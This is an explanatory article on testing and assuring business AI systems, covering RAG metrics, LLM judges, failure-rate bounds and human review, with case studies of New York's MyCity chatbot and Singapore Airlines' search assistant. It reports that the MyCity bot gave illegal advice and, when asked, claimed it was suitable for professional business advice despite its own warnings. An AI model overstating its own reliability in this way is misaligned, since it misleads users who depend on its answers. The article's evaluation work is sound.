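# Testing, human review, answer checks and disclosure for AI systems used in business

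## What testing can show about a business AI system

Businesses and public agencies use AI systems to answer customers' questions, read invoices and medical scans, recommend decisions on insurance claims and write software. Many of the newer systems run on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from a very large body of text and produces answers by predicting what text comes next. Its answers tend to be fluent whether or not they are true. A false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a hallucination can do harm without causing a wrong diagnosis, since bad guidance about paperwork can lead to a billing error or an audit finding.

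An organisation that uses an AI system needs a reason to trust it, and needs to be able to give that reason to other people. Assurance means giving justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated use. The word comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* describes the process as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. Both outsiders and the firm that develops the AI can do this work.

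A test needs a stated requirement and a stated use. Nobody can check the claim that a chatbot is accurate, because it specifies neither. A test can, for example, support or refute the claim that the chatbot gives the correct refund period at least 99 times in 100 to customers who ask about goods they bought in the past year.

### The model and the system around it

Customers almost always use a language model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the model's instructions, data sources, filters and interface, and the people around it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes the usual software parts in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). An input filter screens what the user types. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions about tone and forbidden topics. An external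 knowledge base supplies facts, and an output filter screens the answer before the user sees it.

Model developers usually test their models before release, and a buyer can use those results to guess where problems may arise, but they don't replace testing the product itself. A public benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a way of marking the answers) might cover law, medicine and history, but not a particular shop's refund policy. The buyer's own changes also affect how the model behaves. IMDA warns that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new material, can weaken the model's safeguards, and that changing the system prompt can fix one failure while causing another. On the other hand, a good filter may stop a bad answer that the model alone would have given. A model's score can therefore overstate or understate how well the product performs.

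IMDA recommends testing both a system's outputs and its components. Output testing assesses the system's responses without examining how it produced them. Component testing examines the parts separately, or removes one at a time to see what changes. Component testing is useful even when the outputs look fine, because a chatbot can correctly answer a question about a policy after retrieving the wrong documents. It may then fail when the policy changes.

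### How a retrieval system answers a question

Many business systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and the model then writes its answer from them. Suppose a customer asks an electronics shop's chatbot how long she has to return a television.

Before she arrives, the shop's developers split its policy documents into passages and prepare them for searching, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers that places it near passages of similar meaning. Her question goes through the input filter to the retriever, a search component that looks for passages with matching words, matching meaning or both. The generator, which is the LLM, receives her question and the passages and writes a reply. The output filter checks the reply, and the interface displays it.

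Every stage can go wrong:

- The knowledge base may hold last year's policy, which allowed 28 days where the current one allows 21.
- The retriever may return the passage on headphones, or find the general rule and miss the exception for opened boxes.
- The generator may have the right passage and misread it, or add a promise of free collection that appears nowhere.
- A filter may block a reasonable question or let a harmful answer through.
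- The question may fall outside the documents altogether, in which case the system should decline to answer and may not.

The customer is part of the system too, and she can misunderstand a correct reply.

Developers can measure the retriever by its precision (the share of fetched passages that are relevant) and its recall (the share of relevant passages that it fetched). The usual measure for the generator is faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved passages support the answer. A common method splits the answer into separate claims and checks each against the passages. A faithful answer can still be wrong. For example, the system may answer "you have 28 days" because the knowledge base still holds the outdated 28-day policy.

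### Four practices

Organisations mostly rely on four practices to justify trusting such a system, and the practices produce different kinds of evidence.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. Security specialists, subject experts or ordinary users who ask odd questions may do it. It can also be automated, with an attacking LLM that writes a prompt, reads the reply and rewrites the prompt until the system fails. The result is an example of failure, in which a specific input produced a specific output on a specific date.

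Automatic checking uses a program to mark an AI system's answers. Before launch, developers can estimate the system's failure rate by running it on a set of questions and comparing its answers with ground truth, which means reference answers taken from people or records. After launch, a checker can stop a doubtful answer from reaching the user. Simple rules work where the answer is a date or a single letter. For free text, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs. IMDA notes that LLM judges can score the same answer differently from one run to the next, can favour longer answers, and can have the same weaknesses they are used to test for.

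A human checkpoint is a point at which a person must review an AI output or action before it takes effect. It provides evidence in the form of interceptions, which are wrong outputs that a reviewer stopped. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias gets worse when the system produces more than reviewers can read properly. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, therefore asks organisations to record what reviewers do with the errors that reach them and how often they change an output that was already right. Lonkar also gives a condition for when review is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the output is right, r the probability that it is still wrong after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Accepting the output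 unread costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review pays when q < 1 − r − c/L. If 2% of reviewed items stay wrong and a review costs a hundredth of the loss, review pays as long as the system is right less than 97% of the time. If reviewers become careless and 10% stay wrong, that threshold falls to 89%.

Disclosure tells users what the system cannot do, but it does not correct answers by itself. It can be a general notice or point to a particular weakness. For example, IMDA describes GPT-Legal, a Singaporean tool that summarises court judgments and highlights paragraphs with little support in the source. Whether either kind of disclosure prevents harm depends on whether people read it, understand it and have a practical way to check.

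### Sampling and searching

A tester who wants a failure rate and a tester who wants a failure should choose their questions differently.

To estimate how often a system will go wrong in use, testers need a representative sample of questions, one that resembles what real users will ask, in about the same proportions. If the system gets 6 of 300 such questions wrong, 2% is a sensible estimate of its error rate in use. An adversarial search uses questions chosen because they seem likely to cause trouble. If a red team makes 200 attempts and 40 succeed, the 20% describes only that team's attempts, and a more skilled or less thorough team would have got a different figure. The 40 successes show that the failures are possible, though one success would have been enough to show this.

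Even a big random sample is usually not enough to find rare failures and measure how often they occur. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a random sample with no failures leaves the lower limit on the failure rate at zero, and that raising this limit takes an exceedingly large sample when the true rate is small. In an example from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), direct counting found 8 failures in 100,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs has about a 2.4% chance of containing any failures, while a million runs would produce about 80.

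A red team does not sample its attempts from ordinary use, so its results cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. If the team fails to break the system, that does not show the rate is low. The system may be strong, or the team may have run out of time.

### What a clean test proves

If a tester draws a representative sample and the system passes every question, the true failure rate is still probably above zero. A short calculation gives a limit on how high it could be.

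Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of questions. The chance that the system passes any one question is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A shortcut for finding p is to take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. The rule has been in medical use for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero in a sample of more than 30.

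For n = 300, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. If the true error rate were 1%, a test of 300 questions would still show no errors about one time in twenty.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, a million queries would produce an expected 10,000 failures. The real number could be twelve, or none, but the clean test does not rule out a figure close to 10,000, and neither does an organisation's report of "no errors in testing".

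| Questions, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

In its guidelines, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, though it says there is no magic number. Tests of that size will usually expose common faults but can't show that a fault is rare. IMDA's estimate that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts looks wrong. Replacing 0.05 with 0.0001 in the formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would see at least one such failure only about 63% of the time.

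Lonkar warns that several separate 95% limits do not give 95% confidence in all of them at once. A tester who checks five kinds of failure, with 300 failure-free trials for each, can restore the joint 95% by calculating each limit with 0.01 in place of 0.05, which raises each limit from 1% to about 1.5%. Lonkar also proves that an average score cannot guarantee performance on the item that matters most. If ten skills are weighted equally, a system with full marks on nine and zero on reading the amount payable averages 90%, and beats a system that scores 85% on all ten. An organisation that cares about amounts therefore has to set a separate limit for them.

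### When the limit fails

The 3/n limit rests on four assumptions, and ordinary testing can break any of them.

The trials must be independent. Suppose developers write 30 questions and have an LLM rephrase each one ten ways. If a missing document makes one version fail, the other nine will probably fail too. In the worst case, the 300 trials carry no more information than 30, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. Lonkar makes the same point about invoices that share one supplier's template. Running the same question many times shows how much the answer varies, but it adds no new questions.

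Test questions must resemble those that real users ask. Staff who write test questions tend to know the product and spell its name correctly, whereas customers ask two things at once, leave out the important detail and carry on for several turns. Suppose the test omits a type of question that makes up 5% of real traffic, and the system gets half of those wrong. This adds 2.5 percentage points to the true failure rate, and adding more questions of the types already tested won't reveal it. The users may also change after launch, so a sample that was representative at first may not be a few months later.

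A test result holds only while the system stays as it was on the day of the test, which is hard to ensure because the organisation may not control all the parts. According to Zhou, the answers can change with no visible change to the product's own code when the provider releases a new version of the model, or when someone edits the prompts or the retrieval process or updates the documents. IMDA advises repeating the tests after a significant change, and running a smaller set on a schedule even when nobody thinks anything has changed.

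The scorer must also be correct, because a clean test means only that it recorded no failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For an AI test, the equivalent is the scorer's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs it marks as wrong. If the scorer catches half of them, 300 clean trials support an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate, twice the nominal 1%. The reference answers can also be wrong.

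Even with a reliable scorer, the definition of failure can change which system looks better. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports that one model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs. Another, Gemma, produced almost none, but 14.14% of its outputs were labelled "non-refusal". A tester will prefer Gemma if only gibberish counts as failure, but may well not if only non-refusals count. Before seeing the results, the tester therefore has to define failure, and also check the scorer by giving it answers already known to be wrong and counting how many it passes.

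## New York City's MyCity chatbot, tested by outsiders

On 16 October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, announced a chatbot for people who ran a business there or hoped to open one. It was part of MyCity, an online portal that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) was building to give people a single place to access public services. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), promised owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages, on topics such as complying with regulations and avoiding fines. The city called the bot a pilot in beta, an unfinished version that the public can try. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. Answering from a set body of pages suggests retrieval-augmented generation, though the city published little about how the bot worked.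 The announcement set no accuracy target.

### What the journalists asked

Five months later, reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, tested the bot. They published the results with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented, in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* on 29 March 2024.

The reporters used the public page and typed questions that a landlord, an employer or a restaurant owner might ask, such as whether buildings have to accept Section 8 vouchers (federal help with rent for low-income tenants). The questions they reported have answers in published law, so they could check the replies without relying on the city. According to one reply, a restaurant could refuse cash, although the city council passed a law in 2020 that requires businesses to take it. Another reply suggested that a funeral home could conceal its prices, which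 federal rules forbid. The reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages.

They also alerted Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, who ran her own test and got more false answers, including one that a landlord could lawfully lock a tenant out. A landlord can't lawfully lock out anyone who has lived in a place for 30 days.

The chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same question. According to The Markup, one reporter who asked about housing vouchers was correctly told that landlords must accept them. Ten staff members then asked the same question, and all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz, a business news site, asked the bot a similar question about rental assistance and got the right answer. If the ten attempts were independent, a bot that answers correctly up to about a quarter of the time could still plausibly fail all ten. An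 official who asked the question only once could easily have received a correct answer and stopped testing.

The wrong answer on tips was also in the March report. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) quotes the section of state law that the answer contradicted. The minimum wage error surfaced a few days later. In *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, Allen (2024) reported for Reuters that the bot was still giving the previous year's figure.

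| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes. Discrimination by lawful source of income has been illegal in the city since 2008, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. |
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No. Section 196-d of the state Labor Law forbids it, though employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage. |
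| What is the minimum wage in the city? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour from the start of 2024. |

The minimum wage answer was correct when the bot launched in October 2023, so a test then would have passed it. By January 2024, an employer who relied on it would have been underpaying staff. The bot may have retrieved an outdated page, or the model may have supplied the old figure from its training. Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Allen's questions about the cause.

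These hand-picked questions showed that an official chatbot, open to the public, gave illegal advice on basic points of housing, labour and consumer law. The errors covered several subjects, and other people found some of them, so they are very unlikely to be a fluke. The questions can't be used to calculate an error rate, because The Markup did not say how many its reporters asked in total, and reporters tend to look for answers that would cause trouble. The bot might have been right about nearly everything else. It's also unclear whether anyone acted on the false advice.

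### The city keeps it running

Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for OTI, replied that the bot had already given thousands of people accurate answers. That could well have been true, but it doesn't show how many people got wrong ones.

On 2 April 2024 Adams said that the bot would stay online. He conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" but argued that any new technology has to go into real use before its makers can fix its problems. This is a weak defence of these errors. Real users do ask things that developers never thought of, but someone at City Hall with a list of the rules that employers most often need could have found the minimum wage mistake in minutes.

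OTI told Reuters that it expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week. The magazine Entrepreneur tested the bot on 5 April and found that it now answered some of The Markup's questions correctly. It still incorrectly gave the minimum wage as $15, and it was also wrong about credit card surcharges, for which the rules had changed in February. Developers can fix the answer to a published question without fixing others, so a correct answer to that question is then weak evidence about the rest. The Markup later reported, in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law*, that the city had improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take.

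The city also rewrote the warning on the chatbot's page. Before the March report, a small note said that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also said the bot was trained to provide official business information, and suggested checking answers against the links the bot supplied, though it often supplied none. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* describes the replacement, which was more prominent and called the bot a beta product. The new text warned of "inaccurate or incomplete" responses but no longer used the words "harmful" and "biased". It told users to double-check everything and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice.

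When a reporter then asked whether the bot was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. By January 2026, visitors had to accept the bot's limitations before using it. Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade association for the city's restaurants and bars, had earlier told Reuters that if the warning means an owner has to ask a lawyer whether each answer is right, the bot doesn't save any time.

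When city council members asked about the chatbot's progress in September 2024, Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, confirmed that the city collected data on the accuracy of its answers (citymeetings.nyc, *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity*, 2024). A month later, Alex Foard of OTI told the council that the bot had improved, but he gave few details and said he would need to consult the team responsible (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024).

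### The comptroller's audit

New York City Comptroller Brad Lander, the city's elected financial watchdog, published more detail on 30 December 2025 in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). The audit covers the whole portal from January 2022 to November 2025, and only a few pages of it concern the chatbot. OTI had expanded the chatbot's scope in March 2025 by adding material from 311, the city's general information service.

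The auditors tested the bot and examined OTI's records. In the tests, they asked ordinary questions about government procedures, repeated questions that the press had reported, and tried inappropriate content and languages other than English. They did not publish a score or the number of questions they asked, and they warned that their test results were "not projectable" to the wider population. Like the journalists' tests, theirs can show that the bot had faults but not how common those faults were.

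The auditors found the same inconsistency that The Markup had found 20 months earlier. When they asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, the bot first replied that it had no information because it only covered New York City government topics. They repeated the question and got a detailed answer. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. The bot gave no useful answer about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", but answered in detail about a "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply. The auditors worried that this would disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

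OTI's records for July and August 2025 covered more than 2,200 questions. One of its weekly reports included an analysis of 48 questions that the bot should have answered. The bot had failed to answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The audit does not explain how OTI picked the 48 questions, so the result can't be used as the bot's overall failure rate.

### Why users did not catch the errors

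The page had a feedback form with a one-to-five-star rating, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside it. In those two months, 70 people used the buttons, and 50 of them pressed thumbs down.

OTI and the auditors drew opposite conclusions from these 50 people. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. OTI claimed that negative feedback "hovers around 2.25 percent of all responses", which is about 50 divided by the total number of questions. The auditors correctly objected that this treats everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied. But their 71% describes only the people who gave feedback, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to do so. About 97% of the questions drew no rating, so the true share of dissatisfied users could lie almost anywhere between 2% and 99%.

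Even if every user had rated the chatbot, the ratings would have measured satisfaction rather than accuracy. Users can easily tell when the bot refuses to answer or answers a different question. But a landlord who doesn't know the law and is wrongly told he may turn away tenants with vouchers has no reason to complain, since the answer is clear and may be the one he hoped for. Most of the people who spotted such errors already knew the right answer, including Black and the tenant attorney who posted a screenshot of a wrong answer about withholding rent.

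Some users would find out later that an answer was wrong, perhaps from an inspector or a tenant's lawyer. By then the record of the conversation would probably be gone, because the city's stated policy was to delete data within 30 days, except where it reviewed questions to improve the bot. User feedback can help developers find refusals and confusing replies, but they need someone who knows the rules to read a sample of the answers and find false statements that sound right.

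### The claim of 95% accuracy

OTI said its staff did review the answers every week. In its formal reply, which the New York City Comptroller printed with the audit, OTI put accuracy at 95% to 99% and hallucinations at "nearly zero".

The auditors disputed how OTI had calculated the chatbot's accuracy rate. OTI had divided by the number of prompts in its log of questions and responses, which was smaller than the number of questions users had asked. In a hypothetical case where users ask 1,000 questions, the log holds 900 of them, and reviewers mark 860 as accurate, the rate is about 96% of logged questions but 86% of all questions asked. When the auditors divided by the number of questions asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. OTI's rate also left out answers its reviewers had classed as having "Room for Improvement".

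The lower figures are not a measured error rate either, because they count every question missing from the log as a failure, which may be too harsh, and depend on OTI's reviewers having marked the other answers correctly. There is some reason to doubt the reviewers' marking, because the August report recorded no inconsistent responses, while the auditors found inconsistency by asking a question twice. A reviewer who reads each logged answer once would not notice that kind of error.

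The auditors' range leaves roughly 80 to 170 of the about 1,100 monthly questions without an answer marked as accurate. OTI's lower figure of 95% would leave 55. Neither figure separates harmless refusals from advice to break the law.

The audit made seven recommendations, and OTI disagreed with all of them.

| The auditors recommended | OTI's reason for disagreeing |
|---|---|
| Review whether to continue, change or end the MyCity project | The project was always going to take many years, though OTI would welcome a review of its fit with the new mayor's priorities |
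| Write a detailed plan with costs and deadlines | The auditors were applying a rigid model of project management to work that OTI plans in short cycles |
| Set up a dedicated project management team | At least 15 people already had such roles |
| Hold vendors to their contracts | OTI already did, and had changed or dropped some deliverables |
| Alert childcare applicants who seem ineligible | State rules leave eligibility to social services agencies, and the exceptions are too varied to automate |
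| Meet the city's standards for page speed | MyCity already met them, and the auditors had used the wrong category and an unreliable tool |
| Red-team the chatbot | OTI already did so, and the bot was 95% to 99% accurate |

Only the last of these is specifically about the quality of the chatbot's answers. As evidence of red teaming, OTI cited its weekly review of responses and its monitoring for spam and offensive content. Those checks are useful, but they cover what users happened to ask rather than deliberate attempts to make the system fail. OTI also gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the summary was too brief for them to tell whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers.

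OTI also complained that the auditors had relied on "isolated examples without proportional context". This is a fair point about error rates. The obvious response was to publish a representative sample of real questions, with the chatbot's answers marked by people who know city law, but OTI's reply included no such sample.

### Taking it down

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. That month, at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, he named the chatbot as something to cut and called it "functionally unusable". His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of the transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the bot to save money. By 4 February, 22 months after the first report of illegal advice, the city had taken it offline and put up a notice that the beta test had ended.

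The chatbot's full cost is unclear. Mamdani said it was about half a million dollars, and The Markup cites a reported figure of nearly $600,000 for building the foundations alone, with no clear figure for maintenance. The $100 million in the audit covers all of MyCity. If the summer of 2025 was typical, the bot handled about 30,000 questions in its lifetime, which would put the cost of building it at around $20 a question. Use may have been much heavier in other months.

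The city ended the bot to save money, and there is no sign that it had ever decided what level of error would justify withdrawing it. In March 2024, Black had proposed taking down any bot that can't be run responsibly and accurately. Doing so would have deprived business owners of little, since the web pages behind the answers were already public.

New York City may still struggle to hear about errors in its other AI tools. In August 2026 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, told City & State (2026) that it had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and no formal process for handling the public's concerns about them.

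## Singapore Airlines' search assistant, tested for accuracy

New York City claimed a high accuracy rate for its chatbot without showing a sound way of measuring it. Singapore Airlines (SIA) had an outside firm, Resaro, develop a method for testing the AI search assistant on its public website and run the tests. IMDA, the Singaporean regulator behind the Starter Kit, was a partner in the exercise. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, published in 2025 or later, describes the method in enough detail for another company to copy most of it, but gives no scores.

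Resaro sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that outside testing is an important step towards safe AI. Readers can still judge the method on its merits. An IMDA directory entry describes Resaro as an independent assurance provider that builds AI testing tools. Resaro is a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA.

### Choosing the risk

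The assistant is a RAG system that searches only the airline's own databases, not the web.

The testers listed five things that might go wrong: inaccurate or incomplete answers, offensive content, biased content, leaks of private data, and manipulation by malicious prompts. They then rated how severe and how likely each was, allowing for the safeguards SIA already had. For example, SIA puts instructions before each customer's question and repeats the main safety instructions after it. Even with these safeguards, inaccuracy was still a serious concern, as the airline's own risk assessment had also found. A customer who gets a wrong answer about entry requirements may be unable to board.

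The test therefore covered accuracy and completeness. Resaro says it left out adversarial questions because the assistant's guardrails already dealt with them, but it offers no evidence that they did. SIA would have learned nothing about the other four risks from a good result.

### Where the 2,800 questions came from

SIA had already run several rounds of internal tests with questions from staff in different business units, and had fixed faults that the tests exposed. It gave Resaro the questions, the reference answers and the documents the assistant should have found for each question. Resaro then used an LLM to write new questions and answers, which make up about two-thirds of the final 2,800 test questions. The other third are SIA's questions, altered to include synonyms and misspellings like those customers use.

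According to Resaro's breakdown, none of the 2,800 questions is a real question in its original wording, and the originals came from staff rather than customers. Resaro nevertheless calls the set a mix of real-world and synthetic data. SIA had also used the original questions to improve the assistant. A good score on misspelled versions would suggest that the improvements still work when questions are misspelled, but it's weaker evidence of how the assistant handles questions that nobody at the airline had thought of.

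Resaro doesn't explain how its LLM wrote the new questions. A common method, which IMDA describes, is to generate a question and its answer from a passage in the system's knowledge base. This takes little work, and the passage also serves as ground truth for testing the retriever. But questions made this way are probably too easy. The answer is always in the documents, and the question tends to use the passage's wording, whereas a customer may write "wheelie bag" where the policy uses "cabin baggage". If the passage is out of date, the reference answer will be too, and the test will count the outdated answer as correct. New York's chatbot could have passed such a test on the minimum wage if the city had left an old page in the knowledge base.

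Customers also ask things that the documents don't cover. IMDA recommends testing whether the system declines such questions, and describes a free government tool for this called KnowOrNot. The tool removes pieces of information from the knowledge base one at a time and checks whether the model still tries to answer. Resaro doesn't mention any such questions.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

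Few answers to a travel question are entirely right or wrong. Resaro used an LLM to split each of the assistant's answers and each reference answer into separate claims. A judge LLM then checked whether the reference answer supported each claim in the assistant's answer, and whether the assistant's answer included each claim in the reference answer.

Take an invented airline policy on changing the date of a flight:

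| Claim | In the reference answer | In the assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| You can change the date once | Yes | Yes |
| The change costs $100 | Yes | Yes |
| You pay any difference in fare | Yes | Yes |
| You can make the change online | Yes | Yes |
| You must do it at least 24 hours before departure | Yes | No |
| Group bookings have to phone instead | Yes | No |
| You get the $100 back if you later cancel | No | Yes |

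Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that the reference supports, which here is 4 out of 5, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the reference claims that the assistant included, 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average is. If the assistant had given only the first claim, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.17. The average would be 0.58, but F1 would be 0.29.

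A true claim missing from the reference answer lowers precision just as a false one does. The promise to return the $100 might be correct, and the person who wrote the reference might have left it out. Someone has to read a sample of the low-scoring answers to find out.

Resaro notes that a company may accept low recall if it cares more about precision. IMDA says this may suit a question-answering system because users can ask another question if an answer is incomplete. That works when the user can tell something is missing. The customer in the example has no reason to ask about a 24-hour deadline she has never heard of, so for a travel assistant an omission can do as much harm as a false statement.

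The same average recall score can result from very different numbers of incomplete answers. In Resaro's hypothetical example, a recall score of 0.95 means that 95% of the reference claims appeared in the assistant's answers. If every reference answer has six claims, the missing 5% could come from 5% of the answers, each missing all six claims, or from 30% of them, each missing one. A company that wants to know how many customers get an incomplete answer therefore has to count incomplete answers as well as missing claims.

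### Finding the faulty part

A low F1 score shows that something is wrong without showing where. Resaro therefore tested the retriever and the LLM separately. It measured the precision and recall of the retrieved documents, and the faithfulness of the answer to those documents. Read together, the scores narrow down the fault:

| Scores | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Low answer recall, low retrieval recall | The retriever missed a document that the answer needed |
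| Low answer recall, high retrieval recall | The LLM had the information and left it out |
| Low answer precision, low faithfulness | The LLM added claims that the documents don't support |
| Low answer precision, high faithfulness | The LLM repeated an irrelevant or outdated document, or the reference answer is incomplete |

In the flight example, the developers would first check whether the retriever had found the passage with the 24-hour deadline. If it hadn't, they would try to improve the search. If it had, a clearer instruction to the LLM might help. They would also look for the $100 refund in the retrieved documents. If it wasn't there, the LLM had made it up or carried it over from its training.

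IMDA suggests improving retrieval recall before retrieval precision, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages. But if recall is high and the answers are still poor, the retriever may be giving the model too much text.

Tests of "faithfulness" can also measure different things. In *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation warns that some tests require the documents to support a claim, while others require only that the documents not contradict it. If the airline's documents never mention refunds of the change fee, the claim about the $100 fails the first kind of test and passes the second.

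Resaro ran both stages on altered and unaltered questions. If retrieval recall fell on misspelled questions, that would suggest that the search component handles spelling mistakes poorly, and the developers would know to work on that component first.

### Correcting the judge's count

All these scores depend on the LLM judge, which also makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is its catch rate, the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong, and its specificity is the share of right answers it marks as right.

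To measure both, testers draw a random sample of answers and ask people who know the subject to label each one right or wrong, without seeing the judge's verdict. They also run the judge on the same answers and compare its verdicts with the human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this step and says that most evaluations instead report the judge's raw score, with no margin of error.

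The testers can then correct the judge's count on the full test. If θ is the true share of wrong answers, the judge flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity, and also flags some right answers by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

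true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated error rate is 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. In a test of 1,000 answers, about 67 would be wrong, and the judge would flag 53 of them and miss 14. It would also flag 47 of the 933 right answers, so almost half of its 100 flags would be false alarms.

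The correction is only as reliable as the human labels. If the specificity of 0.95 comes from 200 answers that people marked as right, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. The formula gives 2.8% with a specificity of 0.92 and 10.3% with 0.98. The 6.7% estimate is therefore much less precise than it looks, even before allowing for uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity.

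A poor judge makes the problem worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point change in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points.

### How often judges are wrong

Recent studies have found judges that are too strict and judges that are too lenient, so no standard correction will fit all of them.

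In a test of legal question answering, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge marked 37.9% of the answers wrong and the humans marked 28.0% wrong, partly because the judge rejected correct answers that lacked detail. An organisation that reported the judge's count would have overstated its errors by about a third. *LazyMem* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, found 294 mistakes in 3,768 labels from a judge on one benchmark. In 293 of them, the judge had marked a correct answer wrong.

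The judge in *The RAT* (2026), a study of how to evaluate RAG systems, made the opposite error. It often passed answers that humans had failed, and so overstated the success rate. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may do better. The study also found that a large number of the judge's labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present in AI agents that handle transactions for real users. With a judge that weak, a flagged rate of 10% could mean that between 29% and 56% of the agent's turns are defective, compared with 6.7% in the example above. This range is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the study measured the judge on kinds of defect rather than on single turns. In one batch the judge flagged nothing,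 and the formula can't recover a failure rate from that.

Some studies report much better judges. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), a judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters on a sample of 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.936. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, up to a maximum of 1.) But the comparison excluded answers on which the two human raters disagreed, which are likely to be the hard ones.

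When a judge and a reference label disagree, the label is sometimes wrong. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), human reviewers looked at 25 cases in which a judge seemed to have raised a false alarm. None was clearly a false alarm, and in 22 of them the judge had found a real error that the label didn't cover. Testers who calibrate a judge should therefore reread the disagreements before counting them as the judge's errors.

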